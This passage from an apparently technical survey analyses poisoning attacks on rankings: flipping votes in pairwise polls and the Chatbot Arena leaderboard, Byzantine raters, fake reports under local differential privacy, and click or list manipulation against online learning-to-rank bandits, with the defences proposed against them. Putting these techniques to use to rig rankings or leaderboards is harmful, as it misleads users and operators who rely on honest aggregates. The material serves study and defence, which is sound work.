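The remaining option is to include the attacker's desired order in the problem. Ma and colleagues describe their attacks as untargeted and leave the choice of a winner to future work. A follow-up with the same lead author, *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022), studies targeted attacks on two aggregation methods, the least-squares method used here and a spectral method. It argues that the attacker has to study the victim's algorithm as well as the pairwise comparisons.

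A more direct approach comes from research on decision-making, where an expert fills in a matrix of pairwise comparisons and a formula turns it into weights. In *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method*, Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues (2024) give two algorithms that alter the matrix until two chosen alternatives have equal weights, after which a manipulator can choose which one leads. They also simulate how the ease of manipulation depends on the size of the matrix and on how inconsistent the original judgements were. Their algorithms treat the result of the aggregation as a constraint, so they don't need a surrogate loss.

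The same approach works for votes when the ranker is simple enough. The minimum of 21 changes in the three-item poll came from using the least-squares equations to find the condition for A to finish last, then counting the vote changes needed to meet it. With many items and unequal numbers of votes per pair, every score in those equations depends on every count, so the attacker must again search for changes while accounting for how the ranker responds.

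## Theory of budgets: how much corruption a ranking can absorb

The budget for the attack on the three-item poll limited the distance between frequencies, yet the attack changed 32 votes in a poll of 30. A budget therefore means little until its unit is specified. Two separate questions then remain: how little corruption breaks a particular ranking method, and how much would defeat every possible method.

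### Units of corruption

Work on comparison data states budgets in five main ways:

- the total change to the vote counts, which is the limit $b$ of Ma and colleagues;
- a cap on the change to any single count, their $l$;
- the share of raters whom the attacker controls, who may answer however they like;
- a radius, meaning the largest allowed distance between the clean and corrupted frequencies;
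- a price for each action, with a limit on total spending.

The cost of an attack can simply be one unit per altered judgement, as in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022), where the attacker pays experts "micro-bribes". The number of judgements the attacker must buy depends on how consistent the honest ones are. One of the paper's two algorithms changed fewer judgements than the other only while the inconsistency index of the experts' matrix was at most 0.15. Attacks on clicks usually add up costs over time, and attacks on reward models usually flip a share of the labels; later sections cover both.

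### Six flips in 900 votes

Take a balanced poll of $n$ items in which every pair receives $w$ votes. As in the three-item poll, an item's least-squares score gaps, weighted by votes, add up to its wins minus its losses. With equal weights and scores that sum to zero, this gives

$$\theta_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i - \text{losses}_i}{wn}.$$

Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by number of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) cites a result that Bradley–Terry fits also implicitly follow the Borda count.

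Flipping one vote from "$i$ over $j$" to "$j$ over $i$" lowers $i$'s wins minus losses by two and raises $j$'s by two, so the gap between their scores closes by $4/(wn)$. With $n=10$ items and $w=20$ votes per pair, there are 45 pairs and 900 votes, and each flip closes the gap by 0.02. If $i$ leads $j$ by 0.1, five flips tie them, and six flips, or 0.7% of the votes, swap them.

An attacker who can only add votes for $j$ over $i$ must add eleven, and one who can only delete votes for $i$ over $j$ must delete eleven. Flipping votes is therefore cheaper than adding them if a flip costs less than about 1.8 times as much as a fake vote.

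Bradley–Terry has no such simple formula, but *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) estimates the effect of a vote without refitting the model. If $g$ is the gradient of one vote's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, raising that vote's weight slightly moves the scores at a rate of $-H^{-1}g$. When all the contests are close, this gives a change of $8/(wn)$ in the gap per flip. Bradley–Terry gaps are then about twice as large as least-squares gaps, so five flips still tie the two items. In real votes, too, one flip has roughly the effect of two deletions. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, three flips or five deletions were enough to change the top model. In a smaller dataset, MT-Bench, it took 46 flips or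 92 deletions.

These swaps take few changes partly because the data barely separate the items. In the ten-item poll, the standard error of a gap is about 0.1. If the true gap between two items is 0.1, an unpoisoned poll of this size puts them in the wrong order about one time in six. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the overtaking item's confidence interval must lie entirely above the other's. Passing this test took 13 times as many changes on average.

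Reversing the whole order takes far more flips. Suppose the ten scores are evenly spaced, 0.1 apart. The top five items then have 575 wins together, and in any fully reversed order they can have at most 435. Each flip transfers one win, so the attacker needs at least 140 flips, and 140 well-chosen ones are enough. That is 16% of the votes and 23 times as many flips as swapping two neighbours takes.

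The damage may also come all at once. If the attacker flips votes on each pair in proportion to its winning margin, all the gaps shrink together and the order stays intact until 165 flips, when every item ties. Slightly more flips reverse the whole order. Yao, Zheng and Long (2026), in *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations*, report a "sharp phase-transition" of this kind in Bradley–Terry-style rankings of synthetic and election data. Gaps that shrink together are one possible cause.

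### Converting between units

The table gives the size of the six-flip attack in several units, assuming the clean result for the pair was 11 to 9, the expected result for a gap of 0.1.

| Unit | Size of the attack |
|---|---|
| Votes flipped | 6 of 900 |
| Total change to the counts | 12 |
| Largest change to one count | 6 |
| Pairs affected | 1 of 45 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.004 |
| Mean squared change in frequency | 0.000001 |

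Some conversions between budgets are exact. With $M$ votes, $f$ flips change the counts by a total of $2f$, and the total variation distance between the vote frequencies before and after the attack is $f/M$. A cap of $l$ on each of the $N = n(n-1)$ counts limits the total change to $Nl$, but a limit on the total gives no useful cap on each count, because the attacker can concentrate the whole change on one pair.

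A cap on flips per pair protects this poll only weakly, raising the number of flips the attacker needs from six to eight. With a cap of three, the attacker can close 0.06 of the gap by flipping three votes between $i$ and $j$. Each flipped vote between $i$ or $j$ and a third item closes another 0.01, so five of those complete the swap.

The number of raters an attacker must corrupt depends on how many votes each rater casts. Suppose 20 people each judged all 45 pairs, so that item $i$'s lead of 0.1 equals ten wins. A dishonest rater can vote for $j$ and against $i$ in every pair that includes them, which gives $j$ nine wins and $i$ none. If that ballot replaces an honest one that gave $i$ at least two more wins than $j$, the order changes. Two dishonest raters are almost always enough. The attacker therefore needs to control either 0.7% of the votes or 5 to 10% of the raters to make the same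 swap.

A radius is the hardest unit to interpret. The static attacker must keep the mean squared change in frequency at or below $\alpha$. For a given $\alpha$, the attacker changes the most votes by moving every frequency by the same amount, $\sqrt\alpha$, so the counts can change by up to $MN\sqrt\alpha$ in total. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, each frequency can move by 0.01, which is almost as large as the average frequency of 0.011 across the poll's 90 counts. The attacker can therefore change a typical count of ten votes by nine. Over the whole poll, this adds up to 405 flips out of 900 votes, which can easily reverse the whole order.

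We should therefore compare $\sqrt\alpha$ with $1/N$. With 100 items there are 9,900 counts, and even $\alpha = 0.00000001$ lets a typical frequency double. A radius also does not account for the size of the poll, so if every count is a hundred times larger, the same $\alpha$ allows a hundred times as many false votes. The chi-squared divergence is easier to interpret, because a radius of $\alpha$ lets the attacker flip at most a share $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$ of the votes. At $\alpha=0.01$ that is 7%, or 63 votes here.

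An attack that changes fewer votes can have a larger radius. Five flips on the pair $(i, j)$ tie the two items. One flip on that pair plus half a flip on each of the 16 pairs that join $i$ or $j$ to another item also ties them. The second attack changes almost twice as many votes, but its squared distance from the clean data is only a fifth as large. An attacker who minimises distance will therefore spread the changes over many pairs, while one who minimises the number of changed votes will concentrate them.

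None of these units covers an attacker who adds items, which *Leaderboard Hacking* calls strategic nomination. Suppose $j$'s owner enters a slightly worse copy of $j$, and every voter ranks it just below $j$. The copy loses to $j$ 20 to 0 and to $i$ 11 to 9. If the score is wins minus losses, $j$ gains 20 and $i$ gains 2, so $i$'s lead shrinks from 20 to 2. A second copy puts $j$ ahead by 16, even though every voter has voted honestly.

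### When the true scores can still be recovered

The six-flip attack defeats least squares, but a different method might have recovered the right order from the same data. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies when any method could recover it. The attacker knows the honest data and the true Bradley–Terry scores, and may add, delete or rewrite the results of whole pairs. The paper first ignores sampling noise by assuming that each honest pair has so many votes that its winning share exactly matches the Bradley–Terry probability.

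How much corruption a ranking can absorb depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and an edge for each compared pair. In one example, five items have strengths in the proportions 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the pair's total. Seven pairs have results. To promote the first two items, the attacker rewrites only the three results that link them to the others. All seven results then fit the strengths 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so the item that was weakest now ranks second and the data contain no inconsistency that would reveal the attack.

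The attack works because multiplying the strengths of a whole group by the same number changes no result inside the group, so only the edges between the group and the rest can reveal the change. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the data uniquely determine the true scores if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, honest edges between the groups outnumber corrupted ones.

The theorem assumes exact results, so it does not guarantee that a poll with only 20 votes per pair can absorb the six-flip attack. If the results were exact, the attack would be harmless, because it corrupts one pair and every cut of the ten-item poll crosses at least nine. The attack turns an expected 11–9 result into 5–15. Under the model behind the least-squares ranker, roughly one honest poll in four would contain a pair that misses its expected count by at least six votes, so an operator could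 find the altered pair suspicious but could hardly prove tampering.

Sparse comparison graphs tolerate much less corruption. If film fans compare comedies with comedies and thrillers with thrillers, and only a few pairs link the two groups, an attacker who controls half of those links can move one whole group above the other. In two real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found cuts between groups where corrupting a single pair was enough. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* also notes that a targeted attack's chance of success depends on how complete the comparisons are.

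The theorem gives a simple threshold for well-connected Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair enters the data independently with the same probability $p$. If $p$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\log n/n$, the scores are almost certainly identifiable when the attacker corrupts less than a quarter of each item's edges, and an attacker who can corrupt more than a quarter can destroy identifiability. The threshold is a quarter rather than a half because only about half of an item's edges cross a cut that divides the items equally, so corrupting a quarter of all its edges is enough to corrupt half of those that cross.

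Identifiability doesn't guarantee a fast way to find the scores. The recovery algorithm in the paper looks for contradictions around cycles. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, then A should beat C four to one. If A and C tie, at least one of the three results is wrong. The algorithm

1. lists the short cycles whose results contradict each other by more than sampling noise would explain;
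2. solves a linear programme that gives each edge a suspicion between 0 and 1, keeping the total as low as possible while making each contradictory cycle add up to at least 1 and limiting the suspicion around any one item;
3. deletes the edges with high suspicion;
4. runs an ordinary spectral ranking method on the rest.

With $L$ votes per pair, the error in the scores shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, the same rate as without an attacker. The proof holds when at most a fraction $\log(np)/(125\log n)$ of each item's comparisons are corrupted. Even when every pair has been compared, that is at most 1/125, or 0.8%, so the proof doesn't cover any corruption for an item with fewer than 125 comparisons. The method tolerated much more corruption in simulations with 50 items and about eight comparisons per item. Its error stayed flat until the corruption became too heavy, while the errors of two standard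 methods grew steadily.

A real attacker could break the theorem's conditions in two ways. The limit applies to each item separately, and a seller promoting one product has an incentive to corrupt most of that product's comparisons and leave the others alone. The theorem also treats a pair as corrupted if any of its votes is false. If 5% of raters are dishonest and each pair gets 20 randomly chosen raters, 64% of pairs contain at least one dishonest vote.

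### Dishonest raters on every pair

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) measures the corruption budget by the number of corrupted raters. Of $K$ raters, $F$ are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for participants who may behave in any way and coordinate with each other. The other raters all follow the same Bradley–Terry model.

The target is Rank Centrality, a popular method that scores items using a random walk. The walk tends to move from each item to items that beat it, and an item's score is the share of time the walk spends there. If $k$ honest raters judge each pair in an Erdős–Rényi graph, the relative error shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/(knp)}$, so more votes give more accurate scores.

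A constant share of Byzantine raters stops this improvement, even if they simply always vote for the weaker item. For some true scores, the error stays above a fixed multiple of $F/K$ however large the poll becomes. If the strongest item has twice the strength of the weakest and a fifth of the raters are Byzantine, the proof guarantees only that the error in a large poll is at least about 0.07%. The damage was much greater in the paper's simulations, where Kendall's tau between the true and fitted orders fell to nearly zero with 200 items and about 30% of raters voting for the weaker item.

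The proposed repair removes suspicious raters before running Rank Centrality. For each item, $k$ randomly chosen raters compare it with all of its neighbours in the graph. For every assignment of plus and minus signs to the neighbours, the algorithm adds up each rater's answers with those signs. Honest raters' totals cluster around the median. If too many raters have totals far from the median for some choice of signs, the algorithm drops those raters. This catches raters who collude against a particular subset of neighbours but leaves dishonest raters whose votes look harmless. With $d$ neighbours there are $2^d$ choices of signs, so a faster version splits the neighbours into small groups and takes time proportional to $n^2$.

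The guarantee holds when Byzantine raters are a minority by some fixed margin, the graph has enough edges, and $k$ is at least a multiple of $\log n$. The faster version's relative error is then at most

$$480\,b^{5/2}\max\!\left(\frac{\log n}{k},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log\log n}{\log n}}\right),$$

where $b$ is the strength of the strongest item divided by that of the weakest. The bound does go to zero, but because of the factor of 480 it stays above 1 until $n$ has more than a million digits. Datar and colleagues themselves calculate that with the thresholds from their proof, the filter would do nothing for fewer than about $10^{21}$ items. They used looser thresholds in their experiments, where the filter roughly halved the error against raters who all vote by one fixed random order. Those experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

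No method can reliably recover the true scores when half the raters are Byzantine. Suppose the honest half votes according to one set of scores, and the Byzantine half votes as honest raters would under a very different set. The data would be the same if the two halves swapped roles, so no algorithm can tell which set is true.

On an open website, the attacker can register accounts until they outnumber the honest raters. The method also has to assign pairs to raters in advance and have each chosen rater compare one item with all its neighbours, but volunteers who vote on whatever they like don't provide such data. Honest people also have different tastes, so a filter built on a single Bradley–Terry model may mistake a minority with unusual preferences for colluding attackers.

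### When privacy noise multiplies a fake report

A fake vote can count for much more than a real one if the system adds noise to protect users' privacy. Everything so far has assumed that the two count equally. Under local differential privacy, which Google, Apple and Microsoft have used to collect statistics, each user's device randomises its answer before sending it. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the protection by requiring that no report be more than $e^\epsilon$ times as likely under one true answer as under another. The server corrects for the noise and ranks items by estimated popularity, without using pairwise comparisons.

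In the simplest protocol, kRR, a device with one of $d$ items reports the true item with probability $p = e^\epsilon/(e^\epsilon+d-1)$ and any particular other item with probability $q = 1/(e^\epsilon+d-1)$. To undo the noise, the server subtracts the expected number of false reports and divides by $p-q$. A fake user can skip the randomising step and send the chosen item directly, and the division then multiplies that report by $1/(p-q)$. According to Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, lifting item $a$ past a more popular item $t$ takes an expected

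$$(p-q)(n_t - n_a)$$

fake users, where $n_t$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of honest users who have each item.

With 100 items and $\epsilon=1$, $p-q$ is about 0.017, so 17 fake users can make up a deficit of 1,000 real ones. With weaker privacy ($\epsilon=4$), it takes 349 fake users. If the fake users had to randomise their answers like everyone else, it would take about 1,000 in either case.

The figure of 17 is an average, and the privacy noise is larger. With 100,000 honest users, the difference between two items' report counts varies by about 45 from chance, so an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs about 90 fake users. The noise also makes the ranking of two such items unreliable even without an attack.

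Other protocols let one report support several items. In OUE, a report is a string of $d$ bits, one for each item. At $\epsilon=1$, an honest report for 100 items contains about 27 ones, so a fake report can support 27 chosen items without looking unusual. Making up a deficit of 1,000 takes 231 fake reports, more than under kRR, but the same reports can lift all 27 items. In OLH, a report contains a hash function and one of its values, and supports every item that hashes to that value. The attacker has to search for a function that hashes the items they want to promote to the same value and the items they want to overtake to other values.

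Zhan and colleagues give the attacker the items' true frequencies, but this matters little. An attacker who knew only previously published noisy frequencies achieved at least 90% of the full attack's gain, and one who knew only the order and rough bounds on the frequencies achieved at least 80%. The defences they tested were weak. Normalisation subtracts the lowest estimate from every estimate and rescales the results, which can't change their order. LDPRecover, a method for reconstructing the honest frequencies, reduced the attacker's gain only slightly, partly because it assumes that fake users spread their reports evenly, while this attack concentrates them on the items that are easiest to promote.

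## Theory of corrupted clicks in rankers that learn from live users

Unlike the rankers discussed so far, an online ranker influences which data it learns from. It shows a list, records the clicks, updates its scores and uses them to choose the next list. A false click therefore affects which items users see next, and an item that drops out of the list stops collecting the honest clicks that could correct its score. Theorists treat online learning to rank as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing. The theory mostly concerns rankers that keep one estimate per item. Attacks on rankers trained by gradient steps, such as the one in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026), are covered later with the simulations.

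### Clicks, regret and optimism

In each of $T$ rounds, the ranker chooses $K$ of $L$ items and shows them to one user. A user who examines item $a$ clicks it with probability $\mu_a$. A click model specifies which items the user examines, and there are two standard click models.

Joachims and colleagues' correction for position bias uses the position-based model. The user examines slot $k$ with probability $\kappa_k$ and clicks item $a$ there with probability $\kappa_k\mu_a$, and one user can click several items. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and leaves. If the first two items each attract half of all users, only a quarter reach the third. A click also implies that the user saw and rejected every item above it, but gives no information about the items below.

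Regret is the expected number of clicks lost compared with showing the best list in every round. To keep it low, many rankers use an upper confidence bound, or UCB. They score each item by its observed click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty,

$$U_a(t) = \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_a}},$$

and show the $K$ items with the highest totals. $N_a$ counts how often users have examined the item, and $\alpha$ controls how much the ranker explores. CascadeUCB1 uses this formula. PBM-UCB, its position-based counterpart, can't observe examinations, so it estimates them from the $\kappa_k$.

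With $\alpha=1.5$, after 100,000 rounds the bonus is 0.42 for an item with 100 examinations and 0.04 for one with 10,000. An item whose click rate is $\Delta$ below a rival's keeps returning to the list until its bonus shrinks to about $\Delta$. This takes roughly $\alpha\log T/\Delta^2$ examinations, or about 1,700 for a gap of 0.1 over 100,000 rounds. Regret therefore grows only with $\log T$.

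### Why an efficient ranker is cheap to attack

A ranker fills a one-slot list with either item A or item B. If users click A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, each showing of B loses 0.1 clicks on average, so a ranker with regret $R$ shows B $10R$ times. If users actually click B 50% of the time but an attacker deletes three in five of those clicks, the ranker receives the same kind of data and again shows B about $10R$ times. The attacker deletes about $3R$ clicks in total, and the ranker shows A, now the worse item, in nearly every round.

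The attacker uses its budget only when the ranker tries B, and a good ranker soon stops trying it. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) prove a general version for numerical rewards in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. If a ranker's regret without an attack is at most $R$, an attacker with a budget of $2R$ can make the ranker's regret grow in proportion to $T$.

Success is usually defined by what an attack achieves as the number of rounds, $T$, grows. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires the target item to be in the list in $T-o(T)$ rounds at a total cost of $o(T)$, where $o(T)$ is any quantity whose share of $T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Both $\log T$ and $\sqrt T$ qualify, but 1% of $T$ does not. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang,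 Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) sets the harder goal of putting the target at the top of the list. Neither definition guarantees anything for a particular $T$, so an attack can meet both even if it takes a million rounds to start working.

### Half a click does not exist

Earlier attacks on bandits assumed numerical rewards. Whenever the bandit picked an option other than the target, the attacker lowered the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's estimated reward minus a safety margin.

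Clicks are either 0 or 1, so this doesn't always work. Suppose the threshold has just fallen to 0.3 because several users ignored the target, and a rival has four reported clicks in ten views. If the next user doesn't click the rival, the attacker would have to report −0.7 clicks to bring the average down to 0.3. If the user does click, the attacker would have to remove 1.7 clicks but can remove only one. In milder cases, the attacker needs to remove only a third of a click, and must either delete a whole one, corrupting more than necessary, or leave the rival above the threshold.

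Zuo and colleagues call their solution conservative estimation. When the attacker can't meet the current threshold, they use the last one they could meet. The attacker can always keep the rival below that threshold, because the rival was below it before the round and a new view adds at most one click, which the attacker can delete. The threshold starts at zero, so at first the attacker deletes every click on a rival.

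### Deleting rivals' clicks

Zuo and colleagues assume an attacker who sees each list and each user's clicks, and can change the clicks before the ranker receives them. Someone who has broken into the logging system could do this, but a click farm could not, because it can't delete other people's clicks.

For a list with one slot, they prove that with high probability the UCB ranker shows items other than the target no more than

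$$(L-1)\left(1+\frac{3\log T}{\Delta_0^2}\right)$$

times, where $\Delta_0$ is the safety margin. The number of deleted clicks also grows with $\log T$. For 16 items and 100,000 rounds, a margin of 0.2 guarantees the target 87% of the rounds and a margin of 0.1 guarantees 48%. The attacker can't make the margin as large as they like. A rival's reported click rate can't go below zero, so it can't trail the target by more than the target's own click rate. The theorem doesn't state this condition, but the bound fails without it, and so promoting an item that few people click is expensive.

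In a longer list, other items must fill the remaining $K-1$ slots. An attacker who deleted the clicks on everything except the target would have to keep doing so in every round. Zuo and colleagues therefore pick $K-1$ other items at random and leave their clicks alone, so the ranker settles on those items and the target, and the attacker has little left to do. Against PBM-UCB, the number of clicks the attacker must change still grows with $\log T$ but is multiplied by $1/\kappa_K^2$, which is 25 if one user in five examines the last slot.

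In the cascade model, if the attacker deletes a click, the ranker treats the user as having read the whole list and rejected every item, including the target. The attacker therefore moves the click to the next item down the list that is either the target or one of its companions, if there is one. The theorem for CascadeUCB1 divides by $p^*$, which the paper defines as the product of the first $K-1$ click probabilities, but the argument requires the probability that a user passes those items without clicking, which is the product of the $1-\mu_i$. For four items with click rates of 0.1, this probability is 0.66, while the paper's definition gives 0.0001.

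Another version of the attack doesn't require the attacker to know the ranking algorithm. It deletes each click on an outside item with a probability estimated from the gap between that item and the weakest companion. An item with a click rate of 0.4 would eventually lose about three quarters of its clicks if the weakest companion's rate were 0.1. The attacker still has to know which click patterns the click model permits. The theorem covers only rankers that choose inferior items in at most $O(\log T)$ rounds, and the attack has to alter more clicks than the specialised attacks do.

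The simulations ran PBM-UCB for 100,000 rounds, with 16 synthetic items in lists of eight and with 100 MovieLens films in lists of ten. Deleting clicks on every item except the target failed, even though the number of deleted clicks grew linearly with the number of rounds. Deleting clicks on every item outside a set of companions worked about as well as the full method, which altered 50% fewer clicks on the synthetic data and 40% fewer on MovieLens. Most of the success therefore comes from choosing companions, and the thresholds mainly reduce the number of clicks altered.

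### Changing the page instead of the clicks

In the list-altering attack of Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, the clicks are real, but users see a different list from the one the ranker chose. They suggest that a malicious browser extension could do this. The attacker first uploads $2K-1$ filler items that are less attractive than anything in the catalogue. The better $K-1$ fillers become the target's companions. Whenever the ranker chooses any other item, the attacker replaces it on the page with one of the worse fillers. The ranker then credits the resulting clicks, or lack of them, to the item it chose, so every real item except the target appears less attractive than the companions.

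This attack works on any "no-regret" ranker, meaning one that shows the single best list in all but $o(T)$ rounds. The number of replaced slots is at most $K\,R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$, where $R(T)$ is the ranker's own regret and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest loss from showing a wrong list. The argument is the same as for two items, but $\Delta_{\min}$ can be tiny because all the fillers must be worse than the worst real item. If users click that item 2% of the time, the gap between two fillers is below 0.02, and for a list of five the bound is more than 250 times the regret.

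In the cascade model, the order of the best $K$ items doesn't affect the chance of a click, so low regret doesn't determine which item ranks first. CascadeUCB1 therefore needs a separate theorem, but its guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 50 items, lists of five and 100,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees that the target ranks first in only 46% of rounds, even if users always click the target and never click the fillers. It gives no guarantee if the target's click rate is 0.5.

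The attack did better in simulations with those catalogue and list sizes, on both synthetic data and MovieLens. It put the target on top in most rounds against all five rankers tested. In the position-based model, TopRank took about 500 rounds to accept the target as best, and BatchRank took about 60,000. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the clicks always follow the true click model. But users see one promoted item and four deliberately bad ones, so an operator who tracks total clicks would probably notice the drop.

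### Attacking early and leaving

An early mistake is permanent in BatchRank and TopRank, but not in UCB rankers. BatchRank splits its items into better and worse batches once the evidence is strong enough, and it never merges them again. TopRank similarly keeps a permanent graph of which items beat which others.

The attack-then-quit strategy exploits this. For the first $T_1$ rounds, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else, and then stops. The attacker has to control the clicks in all of those rounds but doesn't need to know the click model. For BatchRank, $T_1 = 16L\log T$ rounds are enough. With $L = 50$ items and $T = 100{,}000$ total rounds, the attack lasts about 9,200 rounds and changes at most five clicks in each.

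For TopRank the requirement is

$$T_1=\frac{4\log(c/\delta)}{\frac KL+\frac14\big(1-\sqrt{1+8K/L}\big)},$$

with $c\approx3.43$ and $\delta=1/T$. That is about 3,500 rounds in the same example. The paper says that $T_1$ grows like $L/K$, but when the list is short compared with the catalogue, the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel and $T_1$ grows like $(L/K)^2$. With 500 items instead of 50, it is about 265,000 rounds, more than the whole run.

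In the simulations, attack-then-quit put the target on top in almost every round against both rankers. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues tried two simpler early attacks on UCB rankers. One deleted all clicks on rival items for 2,000 rounds, and the other clicked the target every time it appeared. Neither worked for long, because the $\log t$ in the bonus keeps growing, so neglected items eventually return to the list and receive honest clicks.

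### Attackers who cannot see other users' clicks

An early attack on a UCB ranker can still succeed if it pushes the rivals' scores so low that they don't return before the run ends. Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025), in *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, show how to do this without seeing any other user's clicks. Their attackers are a group of ordinary visitors who follow a script:

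1. For $C_1$ rounds, nobody clicks anything.
2. For $C_2$ rounds, they click only the items they want to promote.
3. They leave.

The attackers choose a level $w$ below both $1/K$ and the click rate of every item they are promoting. Against CascadeUCB1, the silent phase lasts

$$C_1 = L\left\lceil\frac{\alpha\log T}{K w^2}\right\rceil$$

rounds, by the end of which every item's score is at most $w$. The clicking phase lifts only the promoted items above that level. Honest users then click those items often enough to keep them there, and the rivals stay frozen below $w$ because nobody examines them any more. Both phases grow with $\log T$, and the attack succeeds with probability at least $1-K/T$. A similar attack on PBM-UCB succeeds with probability at least $1-2K/T$.

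The MovieLens test used ten films, lists of three and 500,000 rounds. Chattopadhyay and colleagues counted a rating above three stars as a click and chose $w\approx0.08$. With $\alpha=1.5$, the formulas give 10,260 silent rounds and 1,005 rounds of clicking. The total of 11,265 matches the figure in the paper and is 2.3% of the run. During the silent phase, each film gets 3,078 examinations without a click, just enough to bring its score below 0.08. The promoted films, which ranked fourth, seventh and tenth, then received the most recommendations. Attack-then-quit with the same number of manipulated rounds did not cause linear regret.

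The attack on PBM-UCB took 12,811 rounds and promoted the three least attractive films. Users examined the three slots with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which makes the attack much easier. If every user examined the first slot and only one in five examined the last, the silent phase would be about 360 times as long.

The attackers don't have to break into the system, but they must be its first 11,265 visitors, with no honest users among them, because honest clicks during the silent phase would keep popular films' scores up. The amount of manipulation required also depends heavily on how attractive the promoted items are, since it grows with $1/w^2$. For an item with a click rate of 1%, the silent phase alone would take more than 656,000 rounds, longer than the entire experiment. As in the attack by Zuo and colleagues, the manipulation required is logarithmic in $T$ but is small only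 for items that people already like fairly well.

### Flipping comparisons after the choice

Some online rankers show users two items at a time and record which one wins, a setting called the dueling bandit. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks one such ranker, RUCB, which keeps an upper confidence bound on each item's chance of beating each other item. An item stays a candidate for best only while its bounds against all rivals are at least one half.

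The attacker has a fixed target and waits until the ranker has chosen a pair to compare. If the pair doesn't include the target, the attacker does nothing. If it does, the attacker draws a new result in which the target wins with probability above one half, such as 95%, and flips the real result if the two differ. The ranker soon drops each rival from the candidate set. An attacker who had to choose in advance which results to corrupt would waste effort on pairs that the ranker never compares.

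With $n$ items, the attack flips $O(n\log T)$ results, and the ranker favours the target in all but $O(n^2\log T)$ rounds. In the simulation, ten items competed over 500,000 rounds, and the target was the weakest item, with a 5% chance of beating the strongest. If the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure per rival, the formula gives 93 comparisons with each rival, or about 840 flips at most. The number of flips in the simulation grew at the predicted rate. This attack is simpler than the attacks on clicks. Every comparison has a winner to change, so fractional corrections don't arise. There are also no other slots to fill, and the attacker doesn't need to know the true win rates.

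Lyu and colleagues also propose a defence, AA-RUCB, which widens every confidence bound to allow for up to $A$ flipped results. After $N$ comparisons, $A$ flips can shift a win rate by $A/N$, but the defence widens the bound by only $\alpha A\sqrt{\ln t}/(Nn^2)$ at round $t$, where $n$ is the number of items. For ten items and $\alpha=0.6$, this added margin covers only 2% of the possible shift at round 500,000. It covers the whole shift only after $e^{27{,}778}$ rounds, which is also when the theorem's guarantee begins. In their tests with $A=10\sqrt T$, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the defence may help in practice, but the guarantee begins too late to explain this result.

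### What a robust ranker can promise

Whether a ranker can withstand an attacker with a small corruption budget depends on whether the attacker acts before or after seeing which items the ranker chose. If the attacker must commit first, the ranker can choose items partly at random, so the attacker has to corrupt an item's click even in rounds when the ranker doesn't show it. An attacker who acts afterwards only has to corrupt the click in rounds when the ranker shows the item.

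In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences for lists of one item. In the table, $C$ is the attacker's total budget and $\Delta$ is the gap between the best item and the second-best.

| Attacker acts | Designer knows $C$ | Achievable regret, roughly | Budget that can force linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | No | $L\log^2 T/\Delta + C$ | Order $T$ |
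| After the choice | Yes | $L\log T/\Delta + LC$ | Order $T$ |
| After the choice | No | $\sqrt{LT}+LC^2$ | Order $\sqrt T$ |
| After the choice | No, and regret must stay logarithmic without an attack | No useful bound | Order $\log T$ |

A designer who knows $C$ can add $C/N_a$ to the uncertainty of every item and wait until the evidence outweighs the worst possible corruption. Without that knowledge, the designer has to choose between fast learning and robustness. The ranker in the third row explores more than it would need to without an attack, and this extra exploration forces an attacker to corrupt more clicks. The last row repeats the two-item example. Wang, Zuo and colleagues show that no ranker facing an unknown budget can keep its regret below a power of $\log T$ plus a power of $C$.

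### The mean-of-medians reply

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, appear to achieve just that. Their cascade ranker, M²UCB-V, doesn't need to know $C$, which here counts corrupted rounds, and they give its regret as

$$O\!\left(LC+\frac{L\log T}{\Delta}\right).$$

If $C$ is itself of order $\log T$, so is the regret, and every logarithmic attack fails.

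The two results are compatible only if they concern different attackers. A cascade list with one slot is an ordinary bandit, so the impossibility result applies to M²UCB-V against anyone who acts after seeing the list. Ghaffari and colleagues let the adversary act at that point in their problem statement, but their proofs assume an oblivious adversary who fixes the corruption in advance. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attackers who react to each round, as in the click-deleting, list-altering and dueling attacks.

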